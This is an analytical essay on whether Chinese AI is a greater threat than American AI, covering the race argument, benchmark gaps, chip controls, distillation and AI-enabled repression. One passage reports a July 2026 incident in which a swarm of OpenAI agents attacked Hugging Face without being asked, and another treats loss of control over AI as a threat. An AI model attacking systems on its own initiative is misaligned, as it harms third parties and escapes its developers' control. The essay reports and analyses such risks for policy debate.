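# Is Chinese AI a greater threat than American AI, and what should follow for Western policy?

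## What is being compared, and what would have to be true for it to guide policy?

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Nobody else comes close, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Many people in Western politics and the AI industry believe powerful AI led by China would be worse than powerful AI led by the United States. They have used that belief to argue for limits on chip sales to China, for larger military AI budgets and against regulation at home.

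"Threat" can mean a police state, a war, a coup, a system that nobody can switch off, or a terrorist with expert help, and these would not all harm the same people. Even if a government knew which country's AI was the greater threat, it would still have several policies to choose from.

### The two sides, and what a lead is

The American labs are companies headquartered in the United States that develop frontier or near-frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The federal government buys from them, notably for defence and intelligence, and decides which chips Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, may sell abroad. The Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. They are also commercial companies, but they answer to a party-state in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controls the government and cannot be voted out. Regulations require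 their models to "uphold core socialist values", as Bill Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*.

"China" and "America" are shorthand for many people and organizations that don't all want the same thing. A company that wants customers and a party that wants to stay in power can have different uses for the same model. American leaders disagree in public about how fast AI should be developed.

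"Lead" is also a vague term. Most people use it to mean the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of the other's. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put American systems at least several months ahead. It also counted three other fronts: how well each country uses AI at home, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and how steadily each society gets through the economic upheaval. A country could therefore be behind on models but ahead on use. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) rightly asks which capabilities the lead is in, how big it is and how long it lasts. A three-month lead in office software is a commercial matter, but the same lead in breaking into military networks could have security consequences.

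How much a lead matters also depends on how powerful AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, for advanced AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two presidents agreed to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".

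### How the comparison entered politics

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article openly critical of the race story, says American fears of losing began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used this fear to their advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", which one official later judged to be a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced broad export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to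 make them. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on Donald Trump's first day back in office. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, took it as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, made the military side of the argument more concrete. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, with access to it, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company asked readers to imagine that the CCP had got such a model first.

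Five months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down. He also warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead, a phrase that drew most of the attention abroad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump played down the calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The article also reports that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump and Amodei both wanted America to stay ahead but disagreed about whether it should slow down.

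### Five threats, and who is exposed to each

The word "threat" covers at least five things: repression at home, coercion or war abroad, seizure of power by a few people, loss of control over AI systems, and the spread of dangerous abilities to third parties.

Most Western accounts put repression first. Dario Amodei explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might make it worse because autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI that could read a whole country's messages and list the disloyal would remove much of that limit. Amodei grants that the people most likely to suffer from the CCP's use of it are the Chinese. People in countries that import Chinese surveillance technology are also at risk. Americans have more to fear from repression by their own government. Amodei imagines officials recording conversations in public places on a huge scale,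 perhaps lawfully, and using AI to work out who is loyal.

The CCP can censor Chinese citizens with a model that is good enough for the task, even if it is not the world's best. Amodei comes close to conceding this when he writes that several evenly matched AI powers could each still repress their own people. Keeping China six months behind would therefore do little for a dissident in Xinjiang unless the delay kept the police from getting a tool they lacked.

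Coercion and war depend almost entirely on relative strength. Better drones, cyberattacks or missile defences could let one state dictate terms to another, or tempt it to try. A Chinese advantage would endanger Taiwan, America's allies in Asia and Americans themselves. An American advantage may look threatening from Beijing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian states would then have to liberalise in return for AI's economic benefits or face a superior military. Even Chinese citizens who don't admire the CCP could find that alarming. Countries outside the contest worry that two powers may set the rules for everybody, as Sweta Kumari (2026) describes in *AI slow down*.

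Power can also end up with a handful of people inside the winning country. A president, a general or a company's management could use AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they would otherwise need. Their compatriots would be at risk first, so an American lead may increase this danger for Americans. Amodei ranks the actors he fears by severity: the CCP, then democracies with competitive AI, then undemocratic states that host large datacentres, then AI companies, including his own.

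Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. At the extreme it threatens everyone, and a developer's nationality matters only to the extent that it predicts how careful the developer will be. In the best-known warning so far, a swarm of agents from the American lab OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

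The spread of dangerous abilities depends mostly on how developers release their models. Chinese labs often publish open weights, so anyone, including criminals, terrorists and small hostile states, can download a model's parameters, run it, alter it or strip out its safeguards. The victims of any misuse could live anywhere, including China. Anthropic counts open release against the Chinese labs, but also observes that they seem to be moving away from it and keeping their best models to themselves.

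So there is no reason to expect one ranking of the two countries to hold across all five. Someone could think China is far worse on repression and still expect the first serious loss of control to happen in California, because the most capable systems are there.

### The usual argument in five premises

Anthropic gives one of the fullest recent statements of why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. It competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, which is a reason to check its steps. Its recommendations are mostly about chips and copying. The more common version of the argument, the one that ends in advice to develop AI faster, has five premises:

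1. AI led by China would have worse results than AI led by the United States.
2. China could take the lead.
3. Leading brings a large and lasting advantage.
4. Faster American development makes a Chinese lead much less likely.
5. The safety lost by hurrying costs less than that gain.

Mateusz's critique of the AI race, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly divides the argument into four theses. He complains that people usually debate only the conclusion, that racing is America's best bet, and take the rest for granted.

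Premise 1 compares a Chinese lead only with an American lead. It leaves out how a Chinese lead compares with rough parity, or how a rushed American lead compares with slower progress on both sides. Those are the alternatives a government faces.

Some of the evidence that supporters of Premise 2 cite is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic argues that the most important ingredient of frontier AI is compute, meaning the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and concludes that the controls should be tighter. But the more a lack of chips holds China back, the less likely a Chinese lead becomes, and the less extra American speed is needed to prevent one.

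The argument depends most on premise 3. In its strong form, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2014, wrote of "complete world domination". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) lay out the steps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. AI takes over AI research, so whoever has the best AI improves fastest and a small gap widens. The leader then uses its AI for weapons research until it can easily disarm its opponents. They call this the dominance doctrine. Followers of a second doctrine, the extinction doctrine, largely agree about AI's speed and power but expect people to lose control of it, so the leader would gain nothing. Followers of a third, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance.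 The strong form of premise 3 therefore requires both that AI becomes powerful enough to overwhelm all rivals and that the leader keeps control of it.

A weaker form of the argument needs only an advantage that lasts some years. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it describes a continuing contest instead. Drexel, a critic of Beijing, doubts that either country will hold a dominant lead for long and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

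Premise 4 is harder to accept if China's plans depend on America's, and Mateusz argues that they may. A visible American drive for dominance could set off a matching Chinese effort that would not otherwise have happened. Anthropic also blames part of how close China is to America on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. If that is right, each better American model also gives China a better model to copy, and speed alone may move both countries forward without widening the gap.

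Premise 5 then weighs one side against the other, and a little algebra makes the weighing clearer. Let s be the amount by which hurrying cuts the probability of a Chinese lead, and D how much worse that lead would be than an American one. Let r be the amount by which hurrying raises the probability of a catastrophic accident, and L the loss if it happens. Leaving aside everything else that speed might bring, hurrying pays only if

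s × D > r × L

Premise 1 establishes only that D is greater than zero. Premise 3 makes D large, while premises 2 and 4 make s large. Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by five percentage points and adds one point to the chance of catastrophe. For hurrying to be worthwhile, a Chinese lead then has to be more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. If hurrying cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by only one point, that lead has to be worse than the catastrophe. People who agree completely about the CCP can therefore disagree about whether to hurry.

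### One fear, three policies

A government that accepts premise 1 can speed up its own AI development, slow its rival's, or agree on limits with its rival. Only speeding up requires all five premises.

Advocates of slowing China down, mainly by denying it chips, have to show that the controls work and that China's response will not cancel the benefit. They do not have to show that rapid AI development is safe, because American labs could use the time gained to work on safety instead of going faster.

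Even someone who dreads a Chinese lead in AI has a strong reason to support agreed limits, because they would cap Chinese development. Getting that cap may require American restraint in return. The policy needs some way for each side to tell whether the other is keeping its word.

Governments can also combine the three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and Anthropic argues that such talks go best when America is well ahead. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing is likely to ask what the cooperation consists of if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

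In November 2026, Washington was trying a mixture of restriction and diplomacy. On the 16th, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, over Beijing's objections. On the 19th, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The chip dispute was still unresolved on the 20th, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

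## How close is China to the frontier, and is it racing for the same thing?

The restrictions and the diplomacy of November 2026 were both based on the assumption that China was close behind. Published estimates ranged from near parity to a lag of nine months, mostly because the testers chose to measure different things.

### How many months behind

In late November 2026 the leading public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The 18-point gap is not comparable with the summer's, because a few weeks earlier Artificial Analysis had changed its method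 and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. The article's figure of a nine-month lag is a forecast, based on Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models trailed by three to six months and the assumption that American labs' new defences against copying will hold Chinese labs back further.

Seven weeks before, Bloomberg Intelligence had reported the smallest gap on record. Its analyst Robert Lea compared models on LiveBench, a public set of questions, puzzles and tasks, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap of 3% was down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. But only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. In April, Stanford University's AI Index had also found near parity, with a gap of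 2.7% between the two countries' top models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

China looks further behind when the gap is measured in months. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index of cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. The top open-weight model on the index is GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the closed American models from six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware describes the same figure as a gap in overall intelligence, which seems to be a misreading.

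In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of the best open-weight models in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each needing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these long simulations and treats them as weaker evidence, but they are closer to what a real attacker does.

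The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models on more than hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. CAISI is not disinterested, since the Commerce Department also enforces the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its findings on GLM-5.2's cyber skills match AISI's.

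Epoch AI has a general index that combines many benchmarks. In its data up to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Why the testers disagree

CAISI's own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how one model can look almost level with the best and far behind it.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
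|---|---|---|
| High-school competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, unpublished (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

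Both models score near the maximum on the easier tests, so those tests reveal little about the gap between them. The public tests' questions and answers can also leak into training data. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied that V4 Pro was two months behind. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on.

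CAISI gets from scores like these to a single number with a technique from exam marking called item response theory. Every model i has an ability θᵢ and every task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale it reports, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. That's hard to square with a 3% gap, and I-don't-know-how-many-months is still a separate question.

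Converting a gap in points into months requires another choice. Scores rise in steps as new models arrive, so the trailing country's score rarely matches that of any earlier leading model. An analyst can date the gap from the leading model with the next-higher score, from the one with the next-lower score, or from smooth lines fitted through both countries' results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that the first method makes the gap too short and the second makes it too long, and prefers the third.

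Uneven progress can also make a lag measured in months misleading. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's general index. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. A short lag can mean a large gap in ability if the leading models have just made a jump, as they had in cyber skills. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that it could not use its estimate to predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

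In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported early results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which is only a month older, and completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts.

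Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with America, because Alibaba sells its large Qwen 4 model without releasing the weights and some American companies publish theirs. All the estimates depend on models that outsiders can test, so the true gap is wider if American labs keep stronger models in-house for longer than Chinese labs do. About six months is a reasonable central estimate for general ability, with a larger gap on long, difficult tasks. The evidence that the gap has widened or narrowed since the summer is weak, because the autumn figures come from different tests.

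### Chips, money, power and people

The gap in chips is far larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official who wants to keep the export controls, made the projection Anthropic cited, that Huawei's 2026 output will be 4% of Nvidia's. That figure does not measure China's compute against America's, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, other Chinese firms make chips, and Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented.

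Huawei is behind on quality as well as quantity. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do two quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia lists 50 quadrillion for its Rubin R200 when running models. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, but it would need a great many.

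Estimates of each country's total compute are incomplete. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues could trace only a small part of the world's supercomputer performance, and found about 75% of that part in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's estimates for single models show a similar imbalance. Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 more than 100 times as many, though Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative. Kimi came out four months after Grok 4 and scored about two points lower on the index. Compute matters, but a follower can get close to a leader's results with far less of it.

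American companies also have much more money. Caixin Global reports that Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States. Chinese totals are harder to compare because the state supplies part of the funding. Z.ai, one of the leading Chinese labs, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, though investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026. Lea thinks the Chinese industry may not make a profit until 2030.

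China generates roughly twice as much electricity as the United States, an advantage that worries many Americans. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that power is of little use without chips. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips less of a disadvantage, but it would matter more if China solved its chip problem.

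Qian also doubts the claim that Chinese researchers are going home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek has about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese labs pay around an eighth of American salaries. China does produce a lot of good research, including 41% of the top papers in Stanford's count. Mass surveillance yields plenty of data, but labs increasingly improve their models after the first round of training with specialised exercises and feedback, some of which Chinese labs still buy.

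### Copied answers and borrowed chips

Following takes fewer resources than leading because Chinese researchers can read published work, learn from American products which methods work, and skip many failed experiments. Their engineers have also become very good at saving compute. American officials and companies say that two less legitimate methods account for much of the rest of China's progress.

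The first is distillation. A lab opens many accounts with an American company, often through intermediaries that hide who the customer is, and sends the company's model huge numbers of questions. The lab then trains its own model on the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, so that it learns from worked solutions and needs less trial and error. It is normal for a company to distill its own models, but American labs forbid customers to use distillation to build competitors.

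In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's account records, so its figures are hard to check. Even if the figures are right, they don't measure how much the labs gained from the copying.

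Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with the accusation of copying but don't prove it. A lab can copy only the answers another model gives, and the public versions of American models block much cyber work. A model that relied on copying would therefore probably be better at ordinary coding than at writing exploits. But a lab with too little compute for long and difficult training might produce a model with the same pattern.

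New defences against distillation are providing a better test of how much Chinese progress depends on copying. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and American labs now hide or obscure their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with these measures. If Chinese progress slows over the next few model generations while the supply of chips holds steady, copying was important.

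The supply of chips is changing at the same time, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. Chinese labs have had two ways around the controls. One is smuggling, in which front companies in third countries order chips and ship them on, sometimes with false labels. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure, so the true number is very uncertain.

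Chinese labs can also rent chips abroad. A data centre in, say, Malaysia buys the chips lawfully and a Chinese lab uses them over the internet, so the chips never enter China. For years American rules largely allowed this. After Washington tightened them in the autumn of 2026, Z.ai delayed new models and data centres in the region had spare capacity, according to reports collected by Tom's Hardware. This is what one would expect if the labs had depended on rented chips. DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei's chips, so the curbs may speed up a shift to Chinese chips, the outcome Washington least wants.

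The six-month gap is therefore a poor guide to who could get ahead. Copying helps a lab approach the frontier much more than it helps the lab pass it, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. A Chinese lab that wanted to take the lead would need its own discoveries and the compute to test them. A country with fewer chips can also run fewer copies of a finished model, so two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how much research, hacking or office work those models do.

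### AI Plus or superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questions whether China and the United States are racing for the same thing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the race to superintelligence is mostly an American story. Chinese companies compete hard and the government wants a strong AI industry, but he sees little evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does.

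China's main AI programme, "AI Plus", sets targets for how widely AI is used. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the plan in August 2025 to put AI to work in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party endorsed AI Plus in its proposals for the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, and kept the phrase "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in core technologies such as chips. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be self-reliant and geared to applications.

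Chinese officials sometimes use a term that translators render as AGI. The Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it a month later. But the phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which would cover any modern chatbot, so Western readers can easily mistake a more modest plan for an AGI strategy. Qian similarly complains that Western accounts treat China's stated ambitions as if it had already achieved them.

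The founders of Chinese labs are much less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025, describing AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on AI and cloud infrastructure. Such talk attracts investors and researchers, but it does so in the United States too, so it would be odd to believe Sam Altman about superintelligence and not Wu.

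So Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is stronger for the Chinese state than for the companies. But a government that could not get enough chips to lead at the frontier would sensibly emphasise adoption, whatever it wanted in the long run. Cheap models would also suit such a government. A full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, although DeepSeek did much worse. We can't tell from the documents alone whether AI Plus reflects what Beijing prefers or what its chip supply allows.

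How China uses its scarce chips would be better evidence. A state racing to superintelligence would probably concentrate its best chips and researchers in one or two labs, and let them spend most of their compute on training and research rather than on serving paying customers. It would especially want AI that can do AI research, since the strongest argument that a lead would last depends on that. A state that cared mainly about adoption would spread the chips around and judge companies by how many factories, hospitals and offices used their products. The market that Lea describes, with more than 1,100 language models and a brutal price war, looks much more like the result of a focus on adoption.

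Secrecy is a weaker sign. A lab that expected to reach superintelligence soon would have good reason to stop releasing its weights, and Alibaba has kept Qwen 4 closed. But a company that simply wanted more subscribers would do the same. Tight travel limits on researchers would also be ambiguous, because Beijing might only want to stop them from taking commercial secrets abroad.

The strongest evidence would come if chips became plentiful, through Huawei's progress or looser American rules. If Beijing then put most of the new supply into a few enormous training projects, China's focus on adoption would look like a temporary response to a chip shortage. If the chips went mainly to cloud services and local industry, Ó hÉigeartaigh's case would be much stronger. Outsiders could see some of this from the size and ownership of new data centres, but it would be much harder to learn what a lab was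 running inside them.

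## Would a Chinese lead be worse for freedom and security?

A shortage of chips makes a Chinese lead unlikely for now. How much Western governments should give up to prevent one depends on what China would do with it. People who fear the worst usually begin by pointing out that a dictatorship needs police officers and soldiers.

### Why dictators need people

To suppress opposition, a ruler has to identify his opponents, decide which of them matter, and then threaten, arrest or kill them. Until recently this work took large numbers of informers, censors and police, as well as soldiers if the police failed. These people can warn a suspect, take a bribe or refuse an order. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. Two years later an elite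 KGB unit in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

Refusal also spreads, because an officer is much safer refusing an order if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. If he expects them to obey, he will probably obey as well, since refusing alone means prison. A ruler can't be sure in advance whether his officers will obey, so he has some reason to avoid orders they might refuse.

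Anthropic and Amodei both think powerful AI may end this dependence on human enforcers. AI could find the disloyal and eventually do the soldiers' work with armed drones. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei lists four tools an autocracy could use against its own people: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda that works on one person for years, and strategic advice from AI.

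A democratic government could acquire all four, but it would face elections, courts and a press that it doesn't control. How well those would hold up in America is a separate question. In China the Party controls the government, the courts and the army, so the risk that people will refuse orders is one of the few limits left. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

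AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Many dictatorships have ended because the army changed sides or because they lost a war. A government that spots every plot early and doesn't rely on the loyalty of its troops has little to fear from its own people. China's government wouldn't need a lead in AI for that, but it would need one to make it hard for foreign powers to force it to change.

The argument probably exaggerates how completely AI would replace people. People would still have to run the data centres, update the models and decide who may give them instructions. A ruler might end up depending on a few thousand engineers and officials instead of millions of police and soldiers, and each of those few could do far more damage by changing sides. AI also doesn't settle who takes control when a leader dies. Machines can already read messages but mostly can't search a flat and arrest the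 owner, so AI is likely to replace informers long before it replaces the police.

### What the police bought, and whether it worked

Beraja, Kao and two other economists tested part of this argument on Chinese data in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. The economists then compared the purchases with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats.

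Police forces bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more AI may have more protests even if the AI prevents many of them. Beraja and colleagues got round this problem with the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. They used 18 kinds of local weather measurement, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest each place would have. Leaving out the adjustments for place and date, they then estimated

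unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI)

where "AI" is the amount that the local police had already bought and "weather" is the unrest that the weather predicts. β₂ came out at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23. So where the police have an average amount of AI, the weather has an effect of 0.92. Where they have one standard deviation more, the effect is 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, which is a quarter smaller. AI and high-resolution cameras together roughly halved the effect, while cameras alone made no difference.

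AI that hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies bought did not have this effect, so the result probably isn't just because places with more AI are better run. But the margin of error is wide, and the true reduction could be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice the estimate.

A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. So the technology replaced some officers, though police forces still needed many. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

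They also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including software for ordinary commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Many economists expect dictatorships to be bad at innovation because inventors fear the state will seize what they build. In facial recognition, the Chinese state gave companies money and data because it wanted control, and these seem to have outweighed that fear.

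These results are least informative about Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps that Beijing calls vocational training centres. This is because Beraja and colleagues left contracts signed by regional governments out of their main analysis, and the regional government signed almost 40% of Xinjiang's police AI contracts. According to Anthropic, security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human staff alone could not manage. But the camps still needed guards, and police still made the arrests. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence that AI can make a large security force more effective, but weaker evidence that AI can replace one.

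Chinese police did all this with the facial recognition of the 2010s. Newer models could analyze what people write and say, and combine it with everything else in their files. China's current models are probably good enough for much of that work.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology

A stronger Chinese AI industry could also spread repression by selling the tools to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215, and the two countries sold to different kinds of customer.

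| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Some of this difference could arise because autocracies are poorer or because China trades more with them in general. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as lasers and turbines, and adjusted for distance and the size of each economy. They found that being a weak democracy or autocracy made a country about 22 percentage points more likely to have a Chinese surveillance deal. For American exports, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. American companies may not disclose sales to dictators, but the pattern was similar when the economists compared China with the rest of the world, excluding the United States.

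Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance systems in years of unrest at home. Their imports of these systems had not been rising beforehand, and their imports of other Chinese technology did not rise with the unrest. Their elections became less free and fair in the same period, while the quality of elections did not fall in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. This doesn't prove that surveillance caused the decline, since a government intent on crushing the opposition may well buy surveillance and rig the vote at the same time.

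This is fairly strong evidence that Chinese AI already helps other autocrats. It also suggests that buyers come to China when they feel threatened. About half of China's deals were with mature democracies, which fits a commercial motive much better than a plan to spread dictatorship. A lead in frontier models would help Chinese companies sell more, but China became the biggest exporter of surveillance AI while American companies led in AI generally.

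### What Chinese models won't discuss

Chinese models may extend the Communist Party's restrictions to foreign users. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models and found that the Chinese ones refused to answer more often.

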